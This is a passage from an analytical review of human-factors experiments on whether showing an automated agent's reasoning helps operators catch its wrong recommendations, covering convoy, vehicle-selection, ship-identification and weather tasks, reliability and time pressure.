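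If operators often receive news before the agent does, the display should list the facts that the recommendation depends on and show when the agent last updated them. The convoy results suggest that the update time should be presented carefully, because "Reported 1 hour ago" leaves the operator to work out whether anything has happened since. Placing the agent's report beside command's latest message about the same hazard would show any conflict between them, although Wright and colleagues did not test such a design.

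Because the researchers scripted the agent, every participant saw the same errors, which made the groups comparable. It also means each convoy experiment's results depend on only six wrong suggestions. Adding participants makes the averages more precise without adding new kinds of error.

One of the six may have contained an accidental clue. In the scripts, a message late in the second mission lists congestion as the hazard but recommends a detour to avoid a possible bomb. Command had just reported that congestion had cleared, so this was probably one of the wrong suggestions. If the message appeared on screen as printed, the mismatch gave participants who saw reasons an extra ground for suspicion. It could not explain the whole difference between 3.25 and 1.14 wrong acceptances, and it would not explain the effect of the age, since both groups with reasons saw the same mismatch.

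The agent's explanations were also unusually short and accurate, describing the information behind each recommendation in a few lines. A real planning system might weigh hundreds of factors, and a short summary could leave out the one that had changed, so the operator would have nothing to compare with command's message.

The participants were recruited through a university, and most were students in their early twenties with a few hours' experience of the task. Trained soldiers might be quicker to connect a message from command with a hazard on the route, so the explanation might help them less. They might also have learned from long experience that the agent is usually right. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, often enough to keep most people alert. Neither experiment varied that rate, though the Army's research on the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies infantry, did.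 If only one detour in 50 is wrong, an operator may stop comparing the agent's reasons with command's messages long before it appears.

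## Australian vehicle-selection experiments and pooled results

The vehicle-selection experiments at the University of Western Australia contain far more wrong recommendations than the convoy studies, so they measure the correct rejection rate more precisely. On average, a more transparent display did not change that rate.

### The vehicle-selection task

Each mission shows an aerial picture of a rural, coastal or urban area, marked with a search area and two vehicles. The vehicles may travel by land, water or air, and a line shows each one's route. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, discoverability (how easily a third party could spot it) and fuel consumption. Lower scores are better.

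The weights are percentages fixed in advance for each mission. In an easy mission, one capability might carry 80% and the others 10% each, so the operator only has to see which vehicle scores lower on the important one. In a hard mission, two capabilities carry equal weight, such as 45% each, and the operator has to compare the vehicles on both.

Four yellow symbols on the map represent environmental factors, such as rain. Each symbol shows which capability the factor affects (T, D or F) and the direction and size of the effect. An alerts window repeats this in words. A factor matters only if it lies on a vehicle's route. One to three of the four factors do, and the operator should ignore the rest.

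The agent, called the Recommender, makes mistakes by leaving out a relevant factor or miscalculating a factor's effect, and sometimes does both in one mission. Participants first learn to do the task without the agent, through a presentation of 20 to 25 minutes and 20 practice missions. The time limit and the agent's reliability vary between experiments.

The low-transparency display corresponds roughly to SAT level 1. It shows little more than the recommendation and a table of the weights, in which more important capabilities have taller rows. The high-transparency display covers all three SAT levels. Its table also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability, and three bar graphs show how the Recommender reached its scores. Gegoff and colleagues compared high transparency with medium rather than low, because the low-transparency display had consistently produced poor results.

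### One omission on two displays

In an illustrative mission with invented figures, fuel consumption carries 80% of the weight. The ground vehicle has a fuel score of 30 and the aerial vehicle has 36, but rain on the ground vehicle's route raises its score to 40, making the aerial vehicle the better choice. The Recommender leaves out the rain and recommends the ground vehicle.

| What the operator sees | Low transparency | High transparency |
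|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Plan A is the ground vehicle | Plan A is the ground vehicle |
| Map and alerts | Scores of 30 and 36, and rain on the ground route that adds 10 | The same |
| Table of weights | Fuel has the tallest row | Fuel has the tallest row, and the ground vehicle is "better" |
| Fuel graph | None | Bars of 30 and 36, a green border around the 30, and no rain symbol |

The low-transparency display does not show whether the Recommender took the rain into account. The operator has to add 30 and 10, compare the total with 36 and conclude that the recommendation is wrong.

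With the high-transparency display, the operator can see that there is no rain symbol above the ground vehicle's bar. Every map has at least one irrelevant factor that should not appear on the graph, so the missing symbol is suspicious only if the operator notices that this rain lies on a route. An operator who looks only at the graph sees a shorter bar, a green border and the word "better", all of which support the wrong plan.

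One in ten correct recommendations contains a harmless error of the kind described earlier, which discourages participants from rejecting Plan A at the first discrepancy.

That shortcut still works well despite the harmless errors. Over 100 missions with an agent that is right 75% of the time, a participant who spotted every error and rejected Plan A each time would catch all 25 wrong recommendations but also reject seven or eight good plans, making about 92 right decisions.

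### An early experiment in which error-catching got worse

Adella Bhaskara of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and her colleagues published a related experiment in 2021, *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, higher transparency lowered the correct rejection rate, worsened sensitivity and made participants more inclined to agree with the agent. The theory of false credibility predicts this result.

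*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that people may not process the extra information well enough to check the advice. That could explain why transparency fails to help, but it does not explain why it did harm in this experiment and not in later ones with a similar task.

The display may be part of the reason. The vehicles in Bhaskara and colleagues' experiment differed in travel time to the search area, search time and fuel consumption, so discoverability was not a factor. That change alone seems unlikely to matter much. How easily participants could compare the agent's working with the raw information would matter more. The later graphs show the adjustment, the factor's symbol and the final score on one bar, so participants can spot an omission with a single glance at the map. A display that presented the agent's conclusions and projections without laying out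 the inputs in this way would give operators more reasons to believe the agent but few new ways to catch its errors.

This explanation is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving one group the 2021 display and another the later graphs, with the same missions and errors. If the correct rejection rate fell only with the 2021 display, its layout would be the cause.

### More good plans accepted, no more errors caught

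The 131 students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* completed 100 missions with each display, and 25 of every 100 recommendations were wrong. About half of the students also saw a label giving the agent's confidence, which made no overall difference. The figures below combine both groups. F compares the difference between the displays with the random variation in the data, and a value below 1 means the difference is no larger than chance would typically produce. Partial eta squared measures the size of an effect, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 large.

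| | Low transparency | High transparency | F | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 | 65.28 | 0.34 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 | below 1 | – |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 24.53 | 0.16 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | 28.62 | 0.18 |

(The paper's own table of these averages prints the two hit rates in the wrong rows, but its separate figures for each group make the direction clear.)

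The students judged 3,275 wrong recommendations with each display, so this null result is much stronger evidence than one based on six errors per person. Even on the pessimistic assumption that a student's scores with the two displays were unrelated, the published standard deviations give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a true gain of more than 6 or 7 points is unlikely. By comparison, the gain from a short reason in the first convoy experiment was 35 points.

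Students' correct rejection rates varied about as much with high transparency (standard deviation 0.21) as with low (0.20). The rates should have spread out more if the display had helped some students catch errors and misled others, so there is little sign that such opposite effects explain the unchanged average. The display could still have made errors easier to spot on some missions and more convincing on others.

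For every 100 missions, these rates produce about 82.5 right decisions with low transparency and 86.5 with high. Nearly all of the difference comes from students rejecting fewer good plans. A student could reach about 92 by spotting every error on the graph and rejecting Plan A each time, so even with high transparency, students must have overlooked many of the errors or noticed them and accepted the plan anyway.

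The students usually had enough time. They had 25 seconds for each mission, and their correct decisions took an average of 11.7 seconds with low transparency and 10.7 seconds with high transparency. However, these averages exclude wrong decisions, including missions marked wrong because the student ran out of time.

In the practice missions, students working without the agent chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time. They did about as well later with the agent and the low-transparency display. They had more experience by then, so the agent may not have helped them at all until the display showed its reasoning.

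When the agent gave wrong advice, students chose the better vehicle only 72% or 73% of the time. Those missions were probably harder than the practice ones, so the wrong advice may not explain the whole 10-point drop from practice, and the drop is a poor basis for judging how much transparency helped. Omitting a factor makes the recommendation wrong only if that factor decides which vehicle is better, so a student who overlooked the same factor without an agent would also have chosen badly.

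The paper's results give little support to its warning to designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. Students were more inclined to agree with the high-transparency display, but they accepted no more of the wrong plans, so the change in c reflects their greater willingness to accept good ones. The 2021 experiment is better evidence for the warning.

### Six experiments pooled

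Tatasciore and colleagues ran two more experiments with an agent that was right 80% of the time. In one condition of each experiment, participants could choose how much the display showed, but the results here are only for the fixed displays.

In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 92% of the good plans with high transparency and 88% with low. Their sensitivity did not improve, but they were more inclined to agree with the agent when transparency was high, with c falling from −0.30 to −0.48. Their correct rejection rate was highest with the low-transparency display. These differences point towards harm from transparency, although they were not significant (p = .09). Under the earlier formula, a fall of 0.18 in c with d′ unchanged would reduce a correct rejection rate of 70%, for example, to about 63%.

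Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that their design had made the graphs less useful. Students had already had six seconds to study the map, the weights and the environmental factors before the recommendation appeared. The experiment also mixed low- and high-transparency missions at random, so students had less chance to develop a routine for reading the graphs.

The second experiment, with 88 students, removed the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. Hits rose again, and correct rejections again did not change. The display made no difference to hits or sensitivity in the first block, but both were higher with high transparency in the third, which suggests that people need practice to benefit from the graphs. The results showed no similar sign that practice helped students use the graphs to catch errors, although each student saw only ten wrong recommendations per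 display.

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these two experiments with four earlier ones from their group. They calculated the average difference between the high- and low-transparency displays in each experiment, then pooled these differences, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments.

| Measure | Pooled effect of high transparency |
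|---|---|
| Hit rate | Increased |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Increased |
| Tendency to agree | Increased |
| Time to a correct decision | Decreased |

In the pooled results, the gain in sensitivity is attributed to hits (accepting good advice). Individual studies show the same pattern. For instance, Tatasciore and Loft found in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that sensitivity rose with transparency, mainly because participants accepted more of the good advice.

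Pooling the six experiments gives a more reliable estimate than any single one of how these graphs affect novices choosing between two vehicles. The pool includes two experiments that only partly replicated the group's usual findings. But all six came from one laboratory and used the same task, with similar graphs and similar kinds of scripted error. The pooled result cannot show whether a different display would expose more errors, because any weakness in the graphs would affect all six experiments in the same way.

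The pooled results also depend on which experiments were included. Sensitivity rose in all four of the earlier experiments, so the pool cannot include Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 study, in which it fell. The pool also appears to leave out *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), which used a similar task and found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate. Shayne Loft worked on both of these studies and on the pooled analysis. There may be good reasons to separate the two studies from the later versions of the task, but including them would probably have reduced the pooled benefits and worsened the result for correct rejections.

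### Identifying ships

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017), a master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, found the same pattern in a small experiment with a different task. It asked 27 staff of the Defence Science and Technology Group to classify vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect. An agent recommended a classification based on the sensors of an uninhabited aircraft.

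The basic display showed a green, yellow or red signal for each of three attributes, such as the vessel's speed and course. The fuller displays added text explaining the agent's reasoning and then its projections. Each participant judged 20 recommendations with each display. Six of each 20 were wrong because the agent lacked information that the participant could see, from the ship's own radar and the identification signals that vessels broadcast.

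| | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Correct rejection rate | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |

Because there were three categories, participants could reject a wrong recommendation but choose another wrong answer, which happened about 3% of the time. Chan did not count these cases as correct rejections.

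The correct rejection rate did not differ significantly between displays. Participants caught 134 of 162 errors with the basic display and 123 and 132 with the fuller ones, so a handful of decisions could account for the differences. The standard deviation of the rate rose from 18 percentage points to 28 and 27 with the fuller displays. Showing the reasoning could have this effect if it helped some people catch errors and misled others, but with only six errors per person, a few participants could also have produced the increase.

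Participants also took longer to correctly reject a wrong recommendation when they could see the agent's reasoning, about 33 seconds compared with 26. They did not take significantly longer to accept a correct one, so the time spent reading the reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Chan suggests that people may feel they need a stronger argument to overrule an agent that shows its reasoning.

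These errors resemble RoboLeader's, since the operator had information that the agent lacked. In the first convoy experiment, participants caught only 46% of the errors without a reason, and showing a short one helped them catch many more. Chan's participants caught 83% with the basic display, about the same share as in the second convoy experiment, where showing a reason also made little difference. The benefit of an explanation may depend on how many errors people would otherwise miss.

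### What the reviews count as better performance

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable to transparency. One of the first, *Agent transparency: A review of current theory and evidence* (Bhaskara, Michael Skinner and Loft, 2020), examined five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but more transparency did not consistently improve performance. Bhaskara had also noted in an earlier report for the Defence Science and Technology Group that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome.

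*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 experiments, in six of which people responded to an agent's proposals. It reports that hits and correct rejections both improved in three of those six, and that no study it covers found a decline in decision accuracy.

Its evidence on correct rejections is weaker than this suggests. Two of the three experiments appear to be the IMPACT experiments on multi-vehicle planning. One showed participants only three wrong plans with each display, and the other found a separate significant effect only for hits. The third appears to be Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment, which the review describes as showing "improved decision accuracy". *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* later reported that participants in that experiment caught fewer errors.

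The two accounts of the 2021 experiment can both be true if they refer to different measures. In a hypothetical example, an agent is right 75% of the time, and a new display raises the operator's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.92 but lowers the correct rejection rate from 0.70 to 0.45. Accuracy rises from 77.5% to about 80%, but d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.28 and the operator misses 55% of the agent's errors instead of 30%. The accounts could also refer to different displays, if a moderate amount of information helped and the fullest version did harm.

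Meta-analyses, which combine results statistically, have not settled whether transparency helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites the two narrative reviews and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, as evidence that transparency can make automation use more accurate. However, in research at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that there is no average benefit, especially when the studies use different tasks and measures. Average task performance can also hide an increase or decrease in how often operators catch errors.

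Summaries leave out even more detail. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's short description of the paper by Tatasciore and colleagues says that greater transparency "improves human accuracy of automation use" but does not mention that the correct rejection rate was unchanged. The abstract of *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another vehicle-selection study from the same university, reports a benefit to "automation use accuracy", which could mean hits, correct rejections or both. A military buyer who read only these summaries could reasonably expect a transparent display to reduce the number of bad plans that operators approve.

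There is still a good case for the display, because rejecting a good plan is also a mistake. If transparency reduces disuse without changing misuse, the display is worth having regardless of how serious each kind of mistake is.

That argument is weaker if the correct rejection rate falls slightly, which the data do not rule out. Over 200 missions with the agent used in the 131-student experiment, operators would accept seven or eight more good plans if the hit rate rose 5 points, and one more bad plan if the correct rejection rate fell 2 points. The low-transparency display would then be better only if accepting a bad plan did more than about seven or eight times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is possible in the field, where a bad plan might lead to the loss of the vehicle and rejecting a good one might only delay the search by a few minutes.

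## Experiments that vary how often the automation is right

The number of bad plans that operators approve depends on how many the agent proposes and what share the operators catch. Most of the experiments described so far kept the agent's reliability fixed at a level between about 60% and 80%. Supervisory monitoring theory predicts that people will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as it becomes more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues used the vehicle-selection task to test this prediction and to see whether a more transparent display would prevent the decline.

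### A vehicle agent at 65% and 90% reliability

Gegoff and colleagues divided 193 people, with an average age of about 21, into four groups. Each person completed 120 missions with either the medium-transparency display, which shows the agent's final figures, or the high-transparency display, which also shows the sums behind them. The agent was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest.

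Reliability has a stricter meaning here than in the other vehicle experiments. The agent counted as reliable on a mission only if its information was accurate and its plan was right, so inaccurate information counted against it even when the plan was right. The less reliable agent gave inaccurate information on 42 of the 120 missions and the more reliable one on 12, though the plan was still right on some of those missions.

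Participants chose one of three answers: accurate information and Plan A, inaccurate information and Plan A, or inaccurate information and Plan B. After each mission they learned whether they had judged both the plan and the information correctly. An answer counted as a hit only if both judgements were right, but choosing Plan B was enough for a correct rejection, because a wrong plan always came with inaccurate information.

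The clearest result is that the agent's reliability affected hits differently with the two displays (interaction p < .001). With the medium display, participants scored fewer hits when the agent was less reliable, and the published averages imply a drop of roughly ten percentage points. With the high display, reliability made no significant difference.

Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency prevented the disuse that an unreliable agent usually causes. That may be right, but the strict scoring allows another explanation. Participants who sent the right vehicle but wrongly marked the information as inaccurate also did not score a hit. People working with an agent that is often wrong might well suspect mistakes that aren't there and still accept the plan. The high-transparency display makes the information easier to check, so it could have raised the hit rate partly by correcting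 those suspicions, without changing which vehicle anyone sent.

### What "did not mitigate misuse" means

The correct rejection rates were as follows. The figure for the medium display at 65% reliability is an estimate from the published test statistics.

| Correct rejection rate | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Medium transparency | about 0.67 | 0.67 |
| High transparency | 0.76 | 0.65 |

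Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency "did not mitigate the misuse associated with high-reliability automation". They base this on the finding that participants caught 11 percentage points fewer errors with the more reliable agent (second row, p = .02).

The p-value of .02 fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same statistic gives about .04. A one-sided test is defensible when theory predicts the direction, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a two-sided p-value of .02. The data are compatible with a drop of about 1 to 21 points.

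The comparison between displays is even less certain, because the interaction for correct rejections was not significant (p = .12). The rows could differ this much by chance, even though one shows a significant drop and the other shows none.

The first row also shows no misuse for transparency to mitigate, because participants using the medium display caught about the same share of errors from either agent. With the 90% agent, the two displays gave nearly equal rates, 0.65 and 0.67. So "did not mitigate misuse" means that operators were no better at catching a reliable agent's errors with the high display than with the medium one, not that the high display made them worse.

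The gap in the second row could equally be described as the loss of a benefit. When the agent was right 65% of the time, participants caught 76% of its errors with the high-transparency display and about 67% with the medium one. This pattern fits the earlier prediction that transparency helps most when people are already looking for mistakes, but it depends on the same uncertain interaction.

The experiment's design supports Gegoff and colleagues' account. Ninety of the 120 missions were identical in the two reliability conditions, including the agent's errors. The less reliable agent was wrong on 30 more missions than the other, and only 30 missions differed, so it must have made all of the other agent's errors plus 30 more. The effects persisted when the researchers analysed only the 90 shared missions, so participants didn't catch fewer of the more reliable agent's errors because those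 errors were harder to spot.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants scrutinised the reliable agent's reasoning less. Participants made correct decisions faster with that agent, averaging 14.3 seconds versus 17.2. But most correct decisions involve accepting good advice, so these times are weak evidence of what participants did when the advice was wrong. Participants trusted the 90% agent more than the 65% agent (3.14 versus 2.30 out of 5), but the display did not affect their trust. The high display therefore apparently did not lower error-catching by making the agent seem more trustworthy.

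The instructions could have changed how much people checked. The experimenters told one group that the agent was "highly reliable" but not perfect, and the other that it was "only reasonably reliable", so the groups differed in what they had heard as well as in what they experienced. Such statements can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants told about possible errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not told.

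Participants also had to judge the accuracy of the agent's information on every mission, which made checking part of the job. An operator who only has to press "accept" has less reason to check the agent's information, so high reliability might reduce error-catching more in ordinary use than it did in this experiment.

### How many wrong plans get through

A lower correct rejection rate does not necessarily mean that operators accept more wrong plans. The number they accept in 100 missions is

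wrong plans proposed × (1 − correct rejection rate).

The definition of reliability implies that the less reliable agent gave at most 35 wrong plans per 100 missions and the more reliable one at most 10. The less reliable agent probably gave at least about 17 per 100, because 20 of the 120 missions differed between the two conditions only in whether the agent's information and plan were right.

| | Wrong plans proposed per 100 missions | Share accepted | Wrong plans accepted per 100 missions |
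|---|---|---|---|
| 65% reliable, medium transparency | 17 to 35 | 33% | 5.5 to 11.6 |
| 65% reliable, high transparency | 17 to 35 | 24% | 4.0 to 8.4 |
| 90% reliable, medium transparency | up to 10 | 33% | up to 3.3 |
| 90% reliable, high transparency | up to 10 | 35% | up to 3.5 |

Operators using the high display accepted a larger share of the more reliable agent's wrong plans than of the less reliable agent's (35% compared with 24%), but fewer in total. This holds even in the least favourable case, in which the less reliable agent proposed only 20 wrong plans and the more reliable agent proposed one in each of its 12 faulty missions.

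At the upper limits, the less reliable agent proposes 3.5 times as many wrong plans. Operators would have to accept 84% of the more reliable agent's errors, instead of 24%, to cancel out the benefit of its greater reliability. That much complacency would be very unusual in this task.

The same figures can help a designer decide whether to spend money on a more reliable agent or on fuller graphs. With the medium display, raising reliability from 65% to 90% would cut accepted errors from 11.6 to 3.3 per 100 missions, again at the upper limits. Keeping the 65% agent and adding the fuller graphs would cut them to 8.4, and that reduction is statistically uncertain. If the agent is already right 90% of the time, Gegoff and colleagues' results give no evidence that the fuller graphs would reduce accepted errors.

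Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. That is fair in this experiment, where the better agent made a subset of the other agent's mistakes. Outside the laboratory, engineers may fix the obvious faults first, and the remaining ones could be harder to spot or do more damage. A buyer comparing two versions of an agent would need to know which errors the newer one still makes.

### A drone swarm and a robot in an infantry squad

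Other researchers had already found that people catch fewer errors from more reliable automation. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect potential targets. When the recommendations were more reliable, participants correctly accepted more of them but correctly rejected fewer. Response times did not change significantly, so participants did not appear to be rushing. The experiment did not vary transparency.

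The same group also ran an experiment in which a swarm was right 70% or 90% of the time and participants worked with or without a transparent display. According to Gegoff and colleagues' summary, higher reliability led people to accept more correct advice, more wrong advice, and more advice without verifying it. Transparency increased both trust and the accuracy of automation use, and its effects did not depend on reliability.

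"Accuracy" could again mean hits, correct rejections or both, though there is one hint that it involved correct rejections. Trust based on the swarm's reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, and trust based on its transparency with more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that trust itself need not be the problem. Operators who trust an agent because they can follow its reasoning may behave differently from those who trust it because it has rarely failed.

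The lack of an interaction between transparency and reliability is weak evidence that transparency had the same effect at 70% and 90% reliability. With only 32 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The Autonomous Squad Member experiment also crossed transparency with reliability. It can't show whether operators catch errors, because participants rated the robot but did not accept or reject its decisions. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), participants watched a simulated infantry squad and its robot while looking out for targets. The robot was right either 67% or 100% of the time. Neither reliability nor transparency affected how many targets participants found, their workload or their awareness of the situation.

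Both versions of the robot gave fairly full explanations. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), both gave the reasons for the robot's actions and the outcomes it expected, and the more transparent version added the logic underlying its decisions.

In this experiment, participants who saw the robot make a mistake rated it as less reliable even if it made no more errors, and their ratings recovered only slowly. Explaining the robot's reasoning did not prevent this. In the earlier inequality, an operator checks more when they believe the agent's error rate (p) is high, so one visible mistake could keep an operator checking for some time. The operator would have to notice the mistake, though, and these participants could see the soldiers respond correctly to the same event.

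Gegoff and colleagues knew of only these two earlier experiments on reliability and transparency together, but there were others. *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019) studied both factors. *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability* (Devlin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied how to communicate uncertainty to people supervising drones. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) compared short and long explanations in a coffee-manufacturing task, with automation that was right 65% or 95% of the time. Longer explanations made trust depend more on reliability.

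### Errors that raw data can and cannot expose

Haley Short's master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (2026), reviews several experiments, including Kaltenbach and Dolgov's. Short varied reliability and transparency in two experiments, each with a different cause of error. The task is very different from military planning, but the contrast between the causes applies to any agent that explains itself.

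Participants advised a school on whether to close for snow. The rule was to close if at least 6 inches fell. An automated system predicted the snowfall, and following its prediction led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. In the transparent version, participants also saw the data behind the prediction: temperature, humidity, air pressure, and whether the wind was carrying the storm towards the school.

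In the first experiment, the forecasts failed because weather is hard to predict. The raw data always agreed with the forecast, so participants could not tell from the data when a forecast was wrong. The out-of-date map described earlier had the same problem.

Short analysed data from 202 students. Before learning the outcome, they trusted individual forecasts about 0.4 points more on a six-point scale when they saw the raw data. But they did not follow the forecasts more often, and they made fewer correct decisions. At first sight, this is evidence that an uninformative explanation does harm.

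The decline in accuracy may be due to differences in the forecasts students saw. Short used a separate list of forecasts for each combination of reliability and transparency. At 90% reliability, for example, the one misleading forecast was 6 inches in the condition without raw data and 4 inches in the condition with it. A forecast of exactly 6 inches is easy to doubt because it is right at the threshold, so some students may have rejected it by luck. Using the same forecasts with and without the data would have separated the effect of transparency from the effect of the numbers.

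In the second experiment, with 163 participants, the forecasts failed because the algorithm miscalculated. This time the raw data conflicted with the wrong forecasts, so participants had a way to catch them, as they do in the vehicle task when a storm symbol is missing. Across both experiments, Short reports a trend towards transparency being most helpful at lower reliability. This resembles the pattern in Gegoff and colleagues' data, where the interaction was not significant.

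Short also found that people relied too little on highly reliable forecasts. In the first experiment, students with the 90% forecasts made significantly fewer correct decisions than they would have by following every forecast. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes this as a general finding about diagnostic aids, that people rely more on better automation but by less than the improvement warrants.

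Operators can accept too many of a reliable agent's errors and reject too much of its good advice at the same time, which complicates any plan to make them more suspicious. A warning that only makes them disagree more often would reduce the first problem and worsen the second. At 90% reliability, if the two mistakes are equally harmful, an 18-percentage-point rise in the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject would only just offset a 2-point fall in the share of correct ones they accept.

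### False alarms, missed threats and very rare errors

An agent that proposes a plan on every mission can fail only by proposing a bad one, but a warning system can either raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, compared these two kinds of error with 68 people who monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid. The aid was prone either to misses or to false alarms. The experimenters made the two kinds of error equally noticeable and did not vary transparency.

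Aids prone to misses and aids prone to false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts, but they changed behaviour differently. Participants complied with warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and they relied more on its silence as a sign that all was well when it was prone to false alarms. Each group appears to have adjusted to the kind of mistake it saw most.

A single reliability figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Two aids could both be right 90% of the time even if one's errors were mostly false alarms and the other's were mostly misses. Operators of the second aid would have good reason to obey its warnings, so they might be less likely to question the occasional false one. Researchers studying warning systems should report separately how often operators catch false alarms and how often they catch misses.

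People's impressions of an agent's reliability may depend on how difficult the tasks it fails on are, as well as on how many errors it makes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged a predictive model to be less accurate if it had failed on tasks that the researchers described as easy. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed a collision-avoidance aid's advice less on harder problems, where it was less reliable and they trusted it less, although one might expect them to want help with those problems. That experiment also varied transparency by adding estimates of the aid's confidence, and found no benefit.

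Operators may also be slow to notice that an agent has become less reliable. If an agent's reliability drops from 90% to 85%, it makes only one extra mistake in 20 recommendations on average, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* uses data from 60 people to study such drops. Reliability started at 75% or 90% and either stayed there or fell by 5 or 10 points without warning. The study did not vary transparency, though an operator who could see the agent's faulty reasoning might need fewer mistakes to realise that something had changed.

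Errors much rarer than one in ten remain hard to study. If an agent were wrong 2% of the time, each participant in a 120-mission experiment would see only two or three wrong plans, and 200 participants would judge about 480 in total. The squad experiment also suggests that people stay wary after seeing a robot fail, so participants would already be on guard when they saw a second wrong plan. Each participant could therefore provide only one judgement of a wrong plan made while expecting no errors.

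## Experiments that vary time pressure and competing tasks

Operators who expect errors still need time to look for them. The earlier inequality implies that a tight deadline or a second task should make people check less, unless the display makes checking quicker. Two vehicle-selection experiments at the University of Western Australia tested this, one with a shorter time limit and one with extra tasks, and transparency did not remove the harm from either change.

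### Twelve seconds instead of 25

Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the agent's choice of vehicle. Twelve seconds is tight for this task. Correct decisions in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would have cut off many of them.

With the shorter limit, participants used the agent's advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

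| Illustrative sensitivity (d′) | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| High transparency | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Transparency adds 0.4 at either time limit, and shortening the limit from 25 to 12 seconds subtracts 0.4 with either display. Transparency therefore helps hurried operators here, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the shorter limit. Its benefit is still large enough to make up for the lost time, since the value is 1.9 both for the low-transparency display at 25 seconds and for the high-transparency display at 12 seconds.

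Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information. But pressure could also interfere with reading the map and the weights, which participants need with either display. If it did similar harm with both displays, there is no particular reason to attribute the harm to the extra information.

Participants also detected fewer of the agent's errors under the 12-second limit, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). The benefit of transparency in this experiment came mainly from hits, so the fuller display probably did little to offset this drop.

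Some of the loss may come from participants who never answered. If Tatasciore and Loft marked unanswered missions wrong, as in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, running out of time on a bad plan would have counted the same as accepting it. In the field, an operator who hasn't answered hasn't approved the plan, unless the system goes ahead by default. This scoring could also overstate the benefit of the transparent display. If the graphs save a second, more people finish in time, and their hit rate rises even if their judgement is no better. Separate figures for missed deadlines would show how much this matters.

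### Other tasks at the same time

In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023), participants used an automated agent's advice to select vehicles, with or without other tasks that the automation did not support. The extra tasks made their use of the advice less accurate, slowed their decisions and raised their workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy when participants had no extra tasks. When they did, it led to more trust, faster decisions and a stronger tendency to agree with the agent, but no reported gain in accuracy.

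By the earlier formula, if busy participants leaned more towards agreeing and their sensitivity didn't improve, they would have caught fewer errors with the fuller display. It isn't certain that this happened. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, reports that the 2023 experiment found better sensitivity with high transparency and no difference in decision time or trust. Both descriptions can be true if the later one averages over missions with and without the extra work. But sensitivity may have improved slightly even when participants were busy, which could have offset part of the shift towards agreeing.

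Competing tasks may undermine transparency more than a deadline does because they give participants a use for the time they save. A participant with 12 seconds and nothing else to do gains little by answering early and may as well spend the time checking, while one with other work can use every second saved and is tempted to accept the recommendation when the display offers a tidy argument for it. This is a conjecture, and the two experiments differ in other ways, but a single experiment that varied both the deadline and the extra work could test it.

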